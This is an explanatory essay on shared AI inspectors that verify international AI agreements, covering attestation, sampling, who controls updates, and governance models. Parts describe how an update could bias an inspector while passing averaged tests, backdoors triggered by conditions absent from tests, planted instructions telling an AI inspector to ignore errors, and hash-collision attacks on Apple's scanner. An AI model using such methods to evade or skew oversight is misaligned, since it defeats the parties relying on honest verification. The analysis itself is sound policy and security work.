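# Who controls updates to a shared AI inspector, and whether that control becomes power over everyone inspected

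## What a shared AI inspector is and how it can be changed

A shared AI inspector is an AI system that several parties, such as states under a treaty or companies under a contract, accept as the judge of whether each of them keeps agreed rules. It would read material that no party would show to a rival, such as source code, computing logs or the traffic of a data centre, and would disclose only violations. So far as public sources show, no such inspector operates between rival states. There are proposals, a few prototypes, and some older institutions that resemble parts of the idea.

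Someone has to retrain a shared AI inspector's model, repair its software and tell it how to interpret rules that turn out to be unclear. Any of these updates can change its verdicts. The maintainer, meaning whoever prepares an update, could use it to treat one party leniently or to demand more of another than the agreement requires. Stealthy capture means gaining control of the verdicts in this way without the other parties noticing or agreeing.

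### Why rivals might want one

The idea in this form comes from Eric Drexler's essay *Security without Dystopia* (2024). Drexler argued that, contrary to the common view, people don't have to choose between invasive surveillance and exposure to new threats. He proposed separate limits on what a monitoring system collects, who may question it, how often, and what it reveals, and used the older term structured transparency for this approach. In his main example, AI systems inside a security boundary have access to rich data and may follow any clue, but may report only specific threats. Human investigators get a limited number of questions tied to a case, and strong evidence can give them further access, much as a subpoena does. Rivals have accepted similar arrangements. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect missile sites and factories, with limits on how often and how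 far the inspectors could go.

The evidence that a rival is keeping its promises about AI is found among the rival's most valuable secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to check compliance without exposing those secrets. They found that machines have one clear advantage over human inspectors, because the parties can verifiably wipe a computer's memory. For the hardest cases they also consider human assessors who live for years in isolated quarters, though they think this is unworkable in most scenarios. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also design for confidentiality, but they warn that verification without restraint could centralise information and power.

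### Fingerprints and signatures

Most of these designs rest on two tools from cryptography. One is the file fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string of characters computed from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work out the file from the string or construct a second file that matches it. A party can therefore hand over the fingerprint of a secret document, reveal the document later, and prove that it hasn't been changed.

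A digital signature is a code that someone makes from a file with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the file and that the file has not changed since.

Neither a fingerprint nor a signature measures what a change does. The fingerprints of two versions of an inspector will look equally different whether the versions agree on every case or differ on the one case that matters. A valid signature is no evidence that the signer understood the file or that the right person held the key.

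### From private data to verdict

The simplest design is called "auditor in a box". If one AI company wants to know whether another has trained a model on forbidden data, the two first write and sign a plan that specifies the inputs, every step of the computation (both ordinary code and the exact instructions to a language model), and the form of the output. The plan runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot access. This region issues an attestation, a signed statement of which code it is running. Each side checks the attestation, then encrypts its private data so that only the sealed region can decrypt it. The language model reads the data, a final piece of ordinary code reduces the result to the agreed form, perhaps a single yes or no, and both sides receive it. A company that thinks it was wrongly flagged can submit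 further evidence, which the box also evaluates under signed instructions.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a similar prototype. An AI auditor reads a private collection of files and may answer each question only with True, False, Unsure or Error. Each answer carries at most two bits, so a 40-question session can leak at most 80 bits, too few to reveal a full 256-bit key. The owner fingerprints every file beforehand and so cannot swap one during the session. Both the owner's system and the auditor sign a running record of what the auditor saw.

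Rowstron tested the prototype on the published code of 21 computer science papers, emulating the sealed processor on an ordinary one. When he paired each codebase with the wrong paper, the system always answered that the code did not implement the paper. It was less consistent on matters of judgement. Three of the questions concerned only the code, such as whether it was of production quality, so the wrong paper should not have affected the answers, but 18 of those 63 answers changed. (Rowstron puts the share at under 20 per cent, which fits a count over all five questions.) When borderline verdicts already vary this much between runs, a small deliberate shift would be hard to detect.

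Rival states could hardly rely on a sealed processor that one side's industry had made. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft of 2026 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore does without any chip that both sides must trust. The draft follows a single request to an AI model:

1. The request enters a data centre and the answer leaves over the same link. A simple device on the link fingerprints the traffic without interpreting it and sends out only the fingerprints. The data centre's owner keeps the traffic itself.
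2. Later the verifying side picks fingerprints at random. The owner must bring the matching data into a guarded evaluation room inside its own facility. Missing or mismatched data count as outright failure.
3. The room holds at least three separate computing systems: one that the owner trusts, one that the verifying side trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each reassembles the request and reruns the model to confirm that it would have given that answer.
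4. Screening software then judges whether the model was on the permitted list and whether the answer served a forbidden use, such as fraud or a covert influence campaign.
5. If the systems agree, the result goes to both sides. For a clean case it need contain no more than the fingerprints of the records in question. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

The AI inspector itself appears only in the fourth step, where Cankaya expects "inspector agents" to do the work that needs judgement. Hausenloy and Li demonstrated an early example, in which a language model used power, memory and temperature data to judge whether a machine was training a model or running one.

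Random sampling keeps the workload small. If a fraction *p* of all records breaks the rules, and the inspector recognises every violation it meets, the probability that *n* checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With one violation in a thousand records, 3,000 checks give a probability of 95 per cent. An update to the inspector can lower this probability even if the written rules, the guards and the sampling stay the same. If the updated inspector recognises only a share *d* of violations, the probability becomes 1 − (1 − *dp*)ⁿ, which is about 26 per cent for the same 3,000 checks when *d* is one tenth.

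### What can change, and who would see it

No treaty has yet assigned the parts of such an inspector, so this table lists the holders that current designs and ordinary practice suggest.

| Layer | Likely holder | What the other parties could see of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | The parties jointly | All of it, since the new text needs their consent |
| Guidance on unclear cases | A secretariat, an expert committee or the maintainer | The text, if the holder publishes it; otherwise only a drift in verdicts |
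| Thresholds and instructions | The maintainer, within a plan that the parties sign | Every altered word and number, though not the effect |
| Model weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves) | The developer of the model | For open weights, a new fingerprint and a copy to test; for a model on a company's own servers, possibly nothing |
| Reference data and acceptance tests (the trials that a new version or an inspected system must pass) | Whoever writes the tests, often in secret | A new fingerprint at most |
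| Host software | The operator of the facility and its suppliers | A new fingerprint in the attestation, if the hardware is sound |
| Signing keys | Custodians whom the parties appoint | A scheduled replacement, but not a theft or a secret copy |

Guidance is the least fixed of these layers. Checking a model against a permitted list is mechanical, as Cankaya points out, but deciding whether an output is evidence of forbidden use takes judgement, and the draft leaves the criteria open. Whoever supplies them can reinterpret the rule without changing its wording. The parties can read any new criteria added to the signed instructions, but if a maintainer introduces them by retraining the inspector on examples, the parties would have to run the old and new versions on the same cases to detect the change.

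Nobody can read model weights the way a lawyer reads a contract, so here too comparison is the main safeguard. Open weights make comparison possible, but they also let a cheat rehearse against an exact copy of the inspector. With closed weights, even a fingerprint can fail to reveal a change. In the tests that Rowstron ran, the package meant for attestation held the auditor's code and prompts, but the reasoning came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview over the internet. If Google had changed the model between two audits, the package's fingerprint would have stayed the same. A single change of this kind could also affect many inspectors at once. *Defense favoured coordination design sketches* proposes, among other things, an AI auditor under joint contract to two organisations. In a related comment on it, a reader argued that tools built on the same class of models will share its failures and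 any favouritism it has.

Harack and colleagues want the parties to build the infrastructure in the open but deliberately keep at least some test content private, because a party that knows the test can prepare for it. This secrecy can also hide abuse. A verifier could add a test of whether a rival's military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so learn of a weakness unrelated to the agreement. The tests therefore need to be checked, and so do the checks. Harack and colleagues suggest neutral assessors and comparisons between independently built tests, but they do not claim to have solved the problem.

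On their assumptions, a great power with unrestricted physical access to the hardware beneath the host software can undermine any control built into the machine. An attestation from that machine would then provide little assurance.

### Proposing, approving and installing

Controlling the updates can mean having the power to propose a change, to approve it or to install it. Proposing a change means preparing it, by writing the patch, retraining the model or drafting the guidance. Approving it means giving consent that the change needs before it can take effect, and an agreement may require this consent from one approver or from some number *k* out of *n*. Installing it means putting it into operation, which requires custody of the necessary keys, weights or facilities.

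In Cankaya's design, different parties could easily hold these powers. The evaluation room can receive new screening programs at any time, and engineers on either side could write them. Before a program runs, a small device checks that both the inspected party and the verifying party have signed it. This check is simple enough to build on hardware that each side can secure for itself, even when the program is far too complex for that hardware. The room is on the inspected party's premises, so nobody can install anything without physical access to that party's site.

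A party that can only propose changes still decides what the others get to consider, which gives it considerable power if it alone has the skill to retrain the model. A party that can only approve changes may block changes to the inspector by withholding its signature, though this would also do it some harm. Harack and colleagues assume that an inspected party may refuse any evaluation whose code it dislikes, and they expect others to read the refusal of a reasonable evaluation as a sign of guilt. Custody of the inspector can also give a party more control than is first apparent. In the prototype that Rowstron built, the questioner can verify the auditor's code, but the inspected party starts the auditor, caps the number of questions, and, by supplying the account key, chooses the outside model that does the judging.

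### Why nobody can leave it alone

Freezing the inspector once the agreement is signed would avoid these problems, and for some components that is the right answer. Cankaya wants the devices on the data centre's links to be unprogrammable, so that an attacker has almost nothing to exploit. But rules will change as AI does, so the draft asks that the parties be able to reprogram the screening software without new hardware.

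Errors will also occur. A fingerprint that fails to match may be the result of cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or software that mishandled an unusual case, and the inspector does not identify which. The agreement will collapse under false alarms if the parties treat every fault as a violation, but ignoring faults could let a cheat hide among them. Someone therefore has to find the common causes of false alarms and correct them, which means updating the inspector.

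Inspected parties also learn to adapt. After the United States limited the chips that Nvidia could sell to China, the company built new ones for that market, which Harack and colleagues cite as the kind of adjustment to expect under any verification scheme. A cruder method is to plant instructions in the files an AI inspector reads, telling it to ignore errors. The inspector must read the files to do its job, so Rowstron accepts that such an attack may sometimes succeed and relies on the signed record to expose it afterwards. That may be enough to deal with one cheat, but the inspector has to be changed to stop others from using the same method.

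An updated inspector can also examine old records, as long as the fingerprints and the underlying data stay in storage. Cankaya counts this as a deterrent, since a cheat would have to fool later versions of the inspector as well as the present one. A party could also pass every inspection this year and be found in breach next year, for the same conduct, by software that did not exist when it acted.

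## The case that control of updates is control of the inspected parties

No agreement can list in advance every decision that the maintainer of a shared inspector will have to make. On the bleakest view, whoever makes these decisions gains power over everyone inspected, even if the written rules never change and every signature is valid. The argument comes from the economics of contracts, and the history of bank messaging and a dispute about scanning phones give it some support.

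### What a contract leaves out

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divided contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract spells out, and residual rights, which cover every use of an asset that the contract doesn't mention. They defined owning an asset as holding the residual rights over it. In their example, a publisher hires a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that a second run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't cover a second run, whoever owns the press decides whether to print it.

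The two sides will probably still agree on the second run, since both can gain from it. They always agree in the model, because they have the same information and can renegotiate at no cost. Ownership affects how they divide the gain. A printer who owns the press can charge more for the job because he can refuse it.

*Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart's Nobel lecture (2017), uses a larger example. A power station locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal, but nobody can foresee which impurities will matter. Ten years later, the contract may allow the mine to deliver coal with a high ash content, which is cheap to dig but expensive to burn, and the mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. The station has no good alternative because the other mines are far away. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

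An agreement on a shared inspector could give the parties specific rights over what the inspector reads, how often it checks and what form its reports take. But it could not settle how to judge a training method that nobody has invented yet, or which known faults to repair first. The maintainer would make those decisions by default unless the agreement named someone else to make them.

Suppose one party starts using a new kind of chip, and the inspector keeps misclassifying ordinary work on it as a forbidden training run. The agreement would allow the maintainer to correct this within a week or put it at the end of the queue. Every week of delay brings more false accusations, so the party would give something up to avoid it, perhaps a vote on another matter or a trade concession. It would give up no more than it would lose from the false reports or from leaving the arrangement, whichever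 is less. Once it concedes, the maintainer makes the correction and the verdicts are accurate again, so an auditor who looked only at the verdicts would then find nothing wrong.

The maintainer's leverage grows as the parties come to depend on the inspector. A state that has rebuilt its data centres around one inspector, or has cut back its own intelligence-gathering because it relies on the reports, is in the position of the power station. In Hart's theory, the station's owner foresees this dependence and may choose a site midway between several mines, even though the coal then costs more to transport. A wary state could keep some facilities outside the scheme, and the agreement would then achieve less even if the maintainer never abused its position.

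A promise to make only honest repairs or "necessary" updates would not help much, because someone has to decide which updates qualify. Grossman and Hart argue that a company that buys another similarly cannot commit to intervening only where this is useful, because residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody could specify beforehand.

Joint ownership may not help either. Hart points out that buying the mine would be worth little if its manager were indispensable, because she could demand a huge pay rise for changing the coal. If only one laboratory can retrain the inspector's model, the parties may own the weights, the keys and the building and still have to accept the laboratory's terms.

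The theory fits an inspector imperfectly. The two firms in the model know the same facts, while a maintainer knows more about its own update than the other parties do, which probably makes its position stronger than the model implies. But the theory is about who gets the larger share of a gain, and getting a larger share is much less power than dictating a rival state's policy. Hart also thinks residual rights can be divided, and that it is sometimes more efficient for several owners to hold them than for one.

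### A biased update that passes its test

Everyone can see a delay. A biased update could give the maintainer leverage that the other parties don't notice.

Suppose that four parties share an inspector, and each carries out 1,000 borderline but lawful activities a year. The inspector wrongly reports 1 in 1,000 of them. An update then raises the error rate to 1 in 100 for party D and leaves it unchanged for A, B and C. On average, the false reports in a year are:

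| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C together | 3 in 3,000 | 3 in 3,000 |
| D | 1 in 1,000 | 10 in 1,000 |
| All four | 4 in 4,000 (0.1%) | 13 in 4,000 (0.325%) |

If the acceptance test allows an overall error rate of 0.5 per cent, the update passes comfortably without anyone falsifying the test. D now has to answer ten false accusations a year instead of one, and each may lead to an investigation and damage its reputation.

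The maintainer could go further. The more parties share an inspector, the higher one party's error rate can rise without the average failing the test. If *N* parties carry out equal numbers of activities, the usual error rate is *e* and the test allows an average of *T*, then one party's error rate can rise to *NT* − (*N* − 1)*e* before the update fails. For the four parties this is 1.7 per cent, or 17 false reports a year. With twenty parties it is 8.1 per cent, or 81 false reports.

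An update can also protect a party that cheats. Suppose that each of the four parties commits 10 real violations a year and the inspector catches 9 of them. If an update makes it catch only 5 of party A's violations and changes nothing else, the overall detection rate falls from 90 to 80 per cent, which is still enough to pass a test that requires 75 per cent. This may be harder to discover than false reports, because a falsely accused D knows that it is innocent and has reason to complain. When reports about A become rarer, its rivals see what they would see if A had started to behave better, and A, which is best placed to know otherwise, benefits from staying silent.

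### Testing each party separately

Applying the limit to each party's own cases removes the effect of averaging. D's error rate of 1 per cent would then exceed a limit of 0.5 per cent, however accurate the inspector was on the other parties' cases. Any serious agreement should include this rule.

Detecting the bias takes many more test cases. If the testers have only 100 of D's activities, a single false report exceeds the limit, yet the biased update has a 37 per cent chance of producing none and passing. The same test would reject a sound update about one time in ten. With 1,000 cases and up to five false reports allowed, the biased update has only about a 7 per cent chance of passing. Testing for missed violations is harder, because the testers need realistic violations by each party. A party that has committed violations will not volunteer them, so the testers would have to stage their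 own.

The inspector also has to behave the same way in testing as in use. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) imagine a coding assistant that attackers have corrupted so that it plants security flaws only in software with signs of American origin, such as particular styles of comment. The attackers could hide the flaws from the developer's tests by adding a second condition, such as the presence of a company name that never appears in those tests. An update to the inspector could similarly single out one party by the language of its logs or the make of its chips, and remain harmless until it encountered something the testers had not included. Banerjee and Aarne consider basic backdoors of this kind already feasible, and think later models might even work for an attacker without any trigger.

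Even if an update fails a separate test, the parties won't know whether anyone intended the bias. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, a report on searching people's devices, the security specialists Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) expect scanners to make more mistakes about minorities even when nobody intends it. For example, a text filter might include Albanian slang for drugs and guns but have been trained on little ordinary Albanian, and so flag innocent Albanian speakers. A maintainer who had deliberately singled out a party could therefore blame a shortage of data, since that would be the true explanation in many other cases.

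To count errors on borderline activities, the testers also need a list of correct answers, and the parties may well disagree about what those are. Whoever writes the list then holds the same kind of residual right as the maintainer.

### Watching and cutting off

Farrell and Newman (2019) described a similar power in networks that nobody had designed for coercion. Money, data and goods tend to flow through a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining the hubs that others already use. A state with legal or physical authority over a hub can read what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out of it (the "chokepoint effect").

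Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. In the early 1970s, the First National City Bank of New York was developing a messaging system, and European banks and its American competitors feared becoming dependent on it. In 1973 they set up SWIFT as a cooperative, with headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were using it. SWIFT was the kind of neutral, member-run body that the designers of a shared inspector might hope for.

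In 1992 SWIFT refused a request for data from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas. These were especially hard to refuse because SWIFT kept a duplicate of its records in Virginia, and for years it secretly supplied data for American counterterrorism. In 2012 the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks, partly because of American pressure and partly because of its own concerns about Iran's nuclear programme. After the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, SWIFT disconnected key Iranian institutions under the threat of American sanctions, even though the EU opposed it.

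A shared inspector need not give its host as much information as SWIFT did. In Cankaya's design, only fingerprints and verdicts leave the site, so a subpoena to the maintainer would yield little. The power to exclude is harder to remove by design. If companies will sell chips only to parties with a clean report, an update that withholds clean reports from one party amounts to an embargo. The danger is greater if the inspector can act on its verdicts. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, studied processors that would sit beside AI chips to verify or enforce agreed rules. They warn against letting one bloc alone design the processors for another's chips, because a deliberate flaw in the part that licenses a chip to run might let the designer restrict the other side's computing.

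Authority over a hub is not always enough to coerce those who depend on it. Farrell and Newman found that a state also needs suitable laws and agencies at home. The United States collected enormous amounts of information from the internet companies on its territory, but it had few legal means of making them cut other countries off, and it saw strategic and commercial benefits in an open internet. Some markets also have no hub. Oil, for example, comes from too many sellers. Coercion also gives its targets a reason to leave. By 2018 Germany's foreign minister was calling for European payment channels less exposed to American pressure, and China was reconsidering its dependence on foreign chips.

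Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defined the term as using one's position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, much as Grossman and Hart's printer does with his press. Edward Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026, argued that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, not just a leading share of the market. The dollar, for example, is involved in nearly 90 per cent of foreign exchange transactions, Nvidia has more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips, and China refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. An inspector that every party agreed to accept as the only judge would have a monopoly from the first day.

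### The dispute over scanning phones

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse in photos that people upload to iCloud. Each phone would compute a perceptual hash of every such photo and compare it with an encrypted list of hashes of illegal images. A perceptual hash is a fingerprint that stays the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Apple's servers could decrypt the matches only once an account had passed a threshold, initially 30 matches, and Apple's staff would look at reduced copies of the photos before reporting anyone. Like a shared inspector, the system was meant to examine private material and disclose only violations.

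Apple could not legally hold child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so it could not check the list of images itself. It first intended to rely on one American organisation, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It then decided to use only images that clearinghouses in more than one country had supplied, as ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* reported. Eric Rescorla, on his blog Educated Guesswork, described the rule as a response to fears that someone would force Apple to include other material.

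Under Apple's (2021) rule, a fingerprint would go on the list only if at least two child safety organisations, under separate governments, had each submitted it. Every phone in the world would get the same list inside the same signed operating system, so nobody could send a special list to a chosen person. Apple would also publish a fingerprint of each version of the list and let outside auditors confirm that it contained only entries the organisations had in common.

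Apple's rule that two child safety organisations must submit the same fingerprint before it goes on the list is a real restraint. A government that wanted to find everyone with a certain photograph of a protest could not add it by pressuring only its own organisation. Abelson and colleagues nevertheless thought that the system could be widened, because Apple also controlled the software. They observed that "only the lack of a software update" kept such scanners from searching text, voice and video. There was already pressure to widen the search, as in 2021 the European Union wanted to detect terrorism and organised crime as well as child abuse. Outsiders also can't tell whether someone has added other images to the list, because they aren't allowed to look at the illegal ones. Apple's audit would show that two organisations had submitted the same fingerprint, but not what was in the picture.

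An attacker might not need to corrupt either organisation. Abelson and colleagues describe how someone could alter a genuine abuse image until its fingerprint also matched an innocent picture. Both organisations might then list the altered image in good faith, because it really is illegal, and the two-list rule would let it through. Apple had compared 100 million lawful photos with the American list and found three false matches. But within 48 hours of the fingerprinting code being published, anonymous programmers had made innocent-looking pictures that matched chosen targets. Apple could infer little from a low average error rate about pictures built to cause errors, just as we can infer little about D from the overall rate in the four-party example.

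Apple had safeguards against secret additions. A second, different fingerprint check on its servers would probably reject a doctored match, and a reviewer would not report a photograph of a protest. An attacker would therefore also have to coerce the reviewers and tell them which innocent pictures to flag. These safeguards are a good defence against secret additions, but they do not help if a government openly orders Apple to search for something else. Apple promised to refuse all such requests, but Abelson and colleagues expected that companies would eventually comply with countries where they have large sales or employ staff.

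Apple delayed the launch after researchers published attacks on the fingerprinting method. Abelson and colleagues also point to systems that went into use. From 2009, China required all new PCs to have Green Dam, which was advertised as a pornography filter but also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities. French and Dutch police got into Encrochat, a chat app popular with drug dealers, by taking over its update server and sending out a doctored version. The police were after criminals, but the method would have worked as well for anyone else who controlled the server.

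States that negotiate an inspector could insist on reading each update and could refuse to install it, whereas an iPhone's owner could escape Apple's scan only by giving up iCloud Photos. But human review would protect states less. A reviewer can usually tell an abuse image from a photograph of a protest at a glance, so a human check at the end can undo a bad entry on the list. A reviewer can't judge so easily whether a training run served a forbidden purpose, and may rely on the same guidance that the maintainer has just changed.

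## The case for one accountable maintainer

If someone has to be able to change a shared inspector, one option is to give that power openly to a single expert body, under a written mandate, and hold it accountable for what it does. The Secretariat of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs nuclear inspections, works roughly this way, and so does the Google team that decides which certificate issuers the Chrome browser trusts. People who favour this arrangement can accept that the maintainer would be powerful, but they argue that shared control would leave the same power in places nobody watches.

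### Why a single body might be safer

In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5, its most capable public model, days after launch. Anthropic disputed that the technique at issue was dangerous and noted that rival models could do the same. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, complained that there was no neutral way to settle the matter. Rival states would find such a dispute even harder to settle, since neither can give the other orders. If both must approve the inspector's guidance, they will tend to deadlock when they read the rule differently. A single maintainer can at least give an answer and apply it to both.

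Delay also helps cheats. Suppose the inspector skips small data centres because they can't support a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that distributed training, which splits one run among separate sites, could let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each complete such a run together. Until someone lowers the cut-off, those sites can take part undetected. If a new evasion appears every six months and the parties take three months to agree on a repair, the inspector can be evaded half the time. If the repair takes two weeks, that falls to about 8 per cent. A later version could still find the violation in stored records, but by then the forbidden model may exist in many copies.

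A single maintainer is also easier to blame for a bad update. If five parties signed it, each can say that it relied on the others' tests, an excuse that a director who signed alone doesn't have. Credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis illustrate the danger of leaving nobody accountable. Hadfield and Clark (2023) note in *Regulatory Markets* that the agencies had legal protection from liability for their errors and that no government body formally oversaw them.

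The argument that a single maintainer is harder to capture is less secure. Every party will watch a single maintainer because it is an obvious target, while a government could influence a shared process through whichever contractor or drafting committee the others had stopped watching. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, draws the opposite conclusion about regulators, calling a central AI regulator a "legal chokepoint" where every profession that AI threatens could lobby to slow AI down. He also argues that capture doesn't require corruption, because regulators of a complex technology find it hard not to defer to firms that understand it better. Watching the maintainer is therefore of limited use to parties who can't follow what it is doing.

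### Letting the inspected choose the inspector

In the American debate, the main rival to a public inspectorate is a market in which the government sets safety outcomes and licenses several independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AI developers hire one of them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire an IVO. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot with up to five IVOs.

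Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that such a market would lower standards. Developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, who would depend on them for repeat business. Strict verifiers would lose clients to lenient ones unless they relaxed their own standards. Weil compares this to the credit rating agencies, which competed for business from the issuers whose securities they graded. If passing also protected developers from lawsuits, they would have reason to do only what was needed to pass.

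Standards can fall even if no verifier becomes less strict. Suppose there are five honest verifiers, each equally likely to catch any share of dangerous faults between 50 and 100 per cent. A developer assigned one at random will get a verifier that catches 75 per cent on average, but a developer who can identify and hire the weakest of the five will get one that catches 58 per cent on average.

Supporters of the market have several replies. Hadfield and Clark would have verifiers compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because a verifier that missed the government's targets could lose its licence. Competitors would have a motive to expose one another's cheating, and officials would have to watch five or ten verifiers rather than a thousand companies. In *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model,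 expects "a race to the top". Under Ball's proposal, if a verifier's negligence is discovered, the government can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses its protection from lawsuits, including those that did nothing wrong. Developers would therefore have reason to avoid a verifier known to be lax.

(Some of these supporters have an interest in the outcome. Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Ball was moving to OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).)

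Weil answers that policing the verifiers would take a public body with enough expertise to second-guess them and enough independence to resist powerful firms. A government that had such a body would have much less reason to outsource the work. Ball's penalty also applies only after someone discovers serious misconduct, and a lax verifier of rare disasters could operate for years before a disaster happened. Officials might also hesitate to strip protection from several large companies at once.

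The market plans also put the hardest judgements in one place, so they differ less from a single-body plan than they seem to. Under the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, according to Hadfield, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would set the acceptable level of risk, working with other agencies and outside experts. In Hadfield and Clark's example, verifiers would have to give "high confidence" that a model was safe from being misused to help make a biological weapon. A single expert group would do the interpretive part of a maintainer's job by deciding, case by case, what counted as high confidence.

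Weil, who doesn't argue for a public monopoly either, would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk loses money by getting it wrong. Fire insurers backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories, the American product tester, in 1894 because they needed to know which electrical goods would start fires. But Weil accepts that private insurers can't cover the most extreme losses, and they are already retreating from AI, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. It is also hard to see what insurance policy could compensate a state for a rival's undetected breach of a treaty. Weil's account of the problem seems to apply to a shared inspector better than his insurance proposal does.

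The market might work better between states in one respect. In the global version that Hadfield and Clark describe, each country licenses the verifiers it trusts, and a company must hire one accepted everywhere it wants to do business. Likewise, if state A hired the verifier but state B decided whose reports counted, a lenient verifier would be useless to A. But Hadfield and Clark doubt that two or three companies could sustain a competitive market of verifiers, and an agreement between great powers might have only two or three parties. B could also refuse to recognise any verifier it didn't control.

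### Plans for an international inspectorate

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, from a 2026 research event at Uppsala University, is the most direct recent proposal for one body. It examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and recommends a new organisation modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The new organisation would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors to investigate anomalies.

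Their data support this less firmly than they suggest. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution under half the time (47 per cent), though that is about ten times the rate for bilateral treaties. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time, so an agreement between only the United States and China would have little precedent for a neutral inspectorate.

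Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so inspection protocols would need continuous revision, but they don't say who would revise them. This matters most for their boldest idea, which is to trigger inspections automatically when computing activity is unusual. States have been reluctant to demand an inspection when a great power backs the suspect, and with an automatic trigger nobody would have to make the accusation. But somebody has to define "unusual", and whoever adjusts the definition decides which states receive inspectors. The researchers leave the calibration to later work.

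*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes draft treaty language that would limit the computing power used in training, track chips and restrict research. It anticipates that the details of inspection might be set out in documents outside the treaty, as they are for nuclear safeguards. This would make them easier to update because the treaty would not have to be ratified again. Whoever controls those documents would also make many of the important decisions. Scher and Thiergart consider having an AI system that both sides trust carry out the evaluations. They think it could check complex properties without revealing secrets, but only if the technology develops favourably.

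### Six ways to hold the maintainer to account

The safety of a single maintainer depends on the controls placed on it. The table lists the controls this position relies on and the most likely way to bypass each.

| Control | What the parties could do with it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Written mandate | Reject an update that exceeds the listed powers | The update stays within the wording but changes how a rule applies |
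| Budget control | Withhold money from a maintainer that plays favourites | The largest payer uses the same threat to obtain favours |
| Reasons for each change | Compare the explanation with the change in verdicts | The stated reason is true but isn't the one that mattered |
| Outside audit | Have other experts run the old and new versions on the same cases | The auditors depend on the maintainer for their cases and their training |
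| Appeal | Take a disputed verdict to a separate panel | The panel applies the maintainer's guidance, and a missed violation gives nobody a verdict to appeal |
| Removal of the head | Dismiss a director who abuses the position | Nobody else can run the system, or one powerful party makes the threat for its own ends |

A mandate can limit powers as well as list subjects. Ball would let his licensing commission approve, investigate and dismiss verifiers but deny it any broad power to make rules. A mandate can also separate judging from enforcing. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety, and Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the evaluator could not block a model's release under OpenAI's plan, while the government could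 under Anthropic's. Separating the two roles achieves less if others, such as chip sellers, automatically penalise a bad report.

Funding is an awkward control because too little of it can also corrupt oversight. The US Federal Aviation Administration had legal authority over Boeing, but Hadfield and Clark describe its oversight before the two 737 MAX crashes as grossly underfunded, and it relied heavily on Boeing to certify Boeing's own systems. Government inspectors had repeatedly reported this weakness before the crashes, but nobody with the power to act on their reports did enough. The case suggests that making one body responsible is not sufficient.

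### When the maintainer alone understands the work

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. Political scientists apply the same theory to international organisations, with the member states as principals and the secretariat as their agent. States delegate to the secretariat because it has time, skill and a reputation for neutrality. These advantages also let it depart from what the states want, and scholars call this freedom agency slack.

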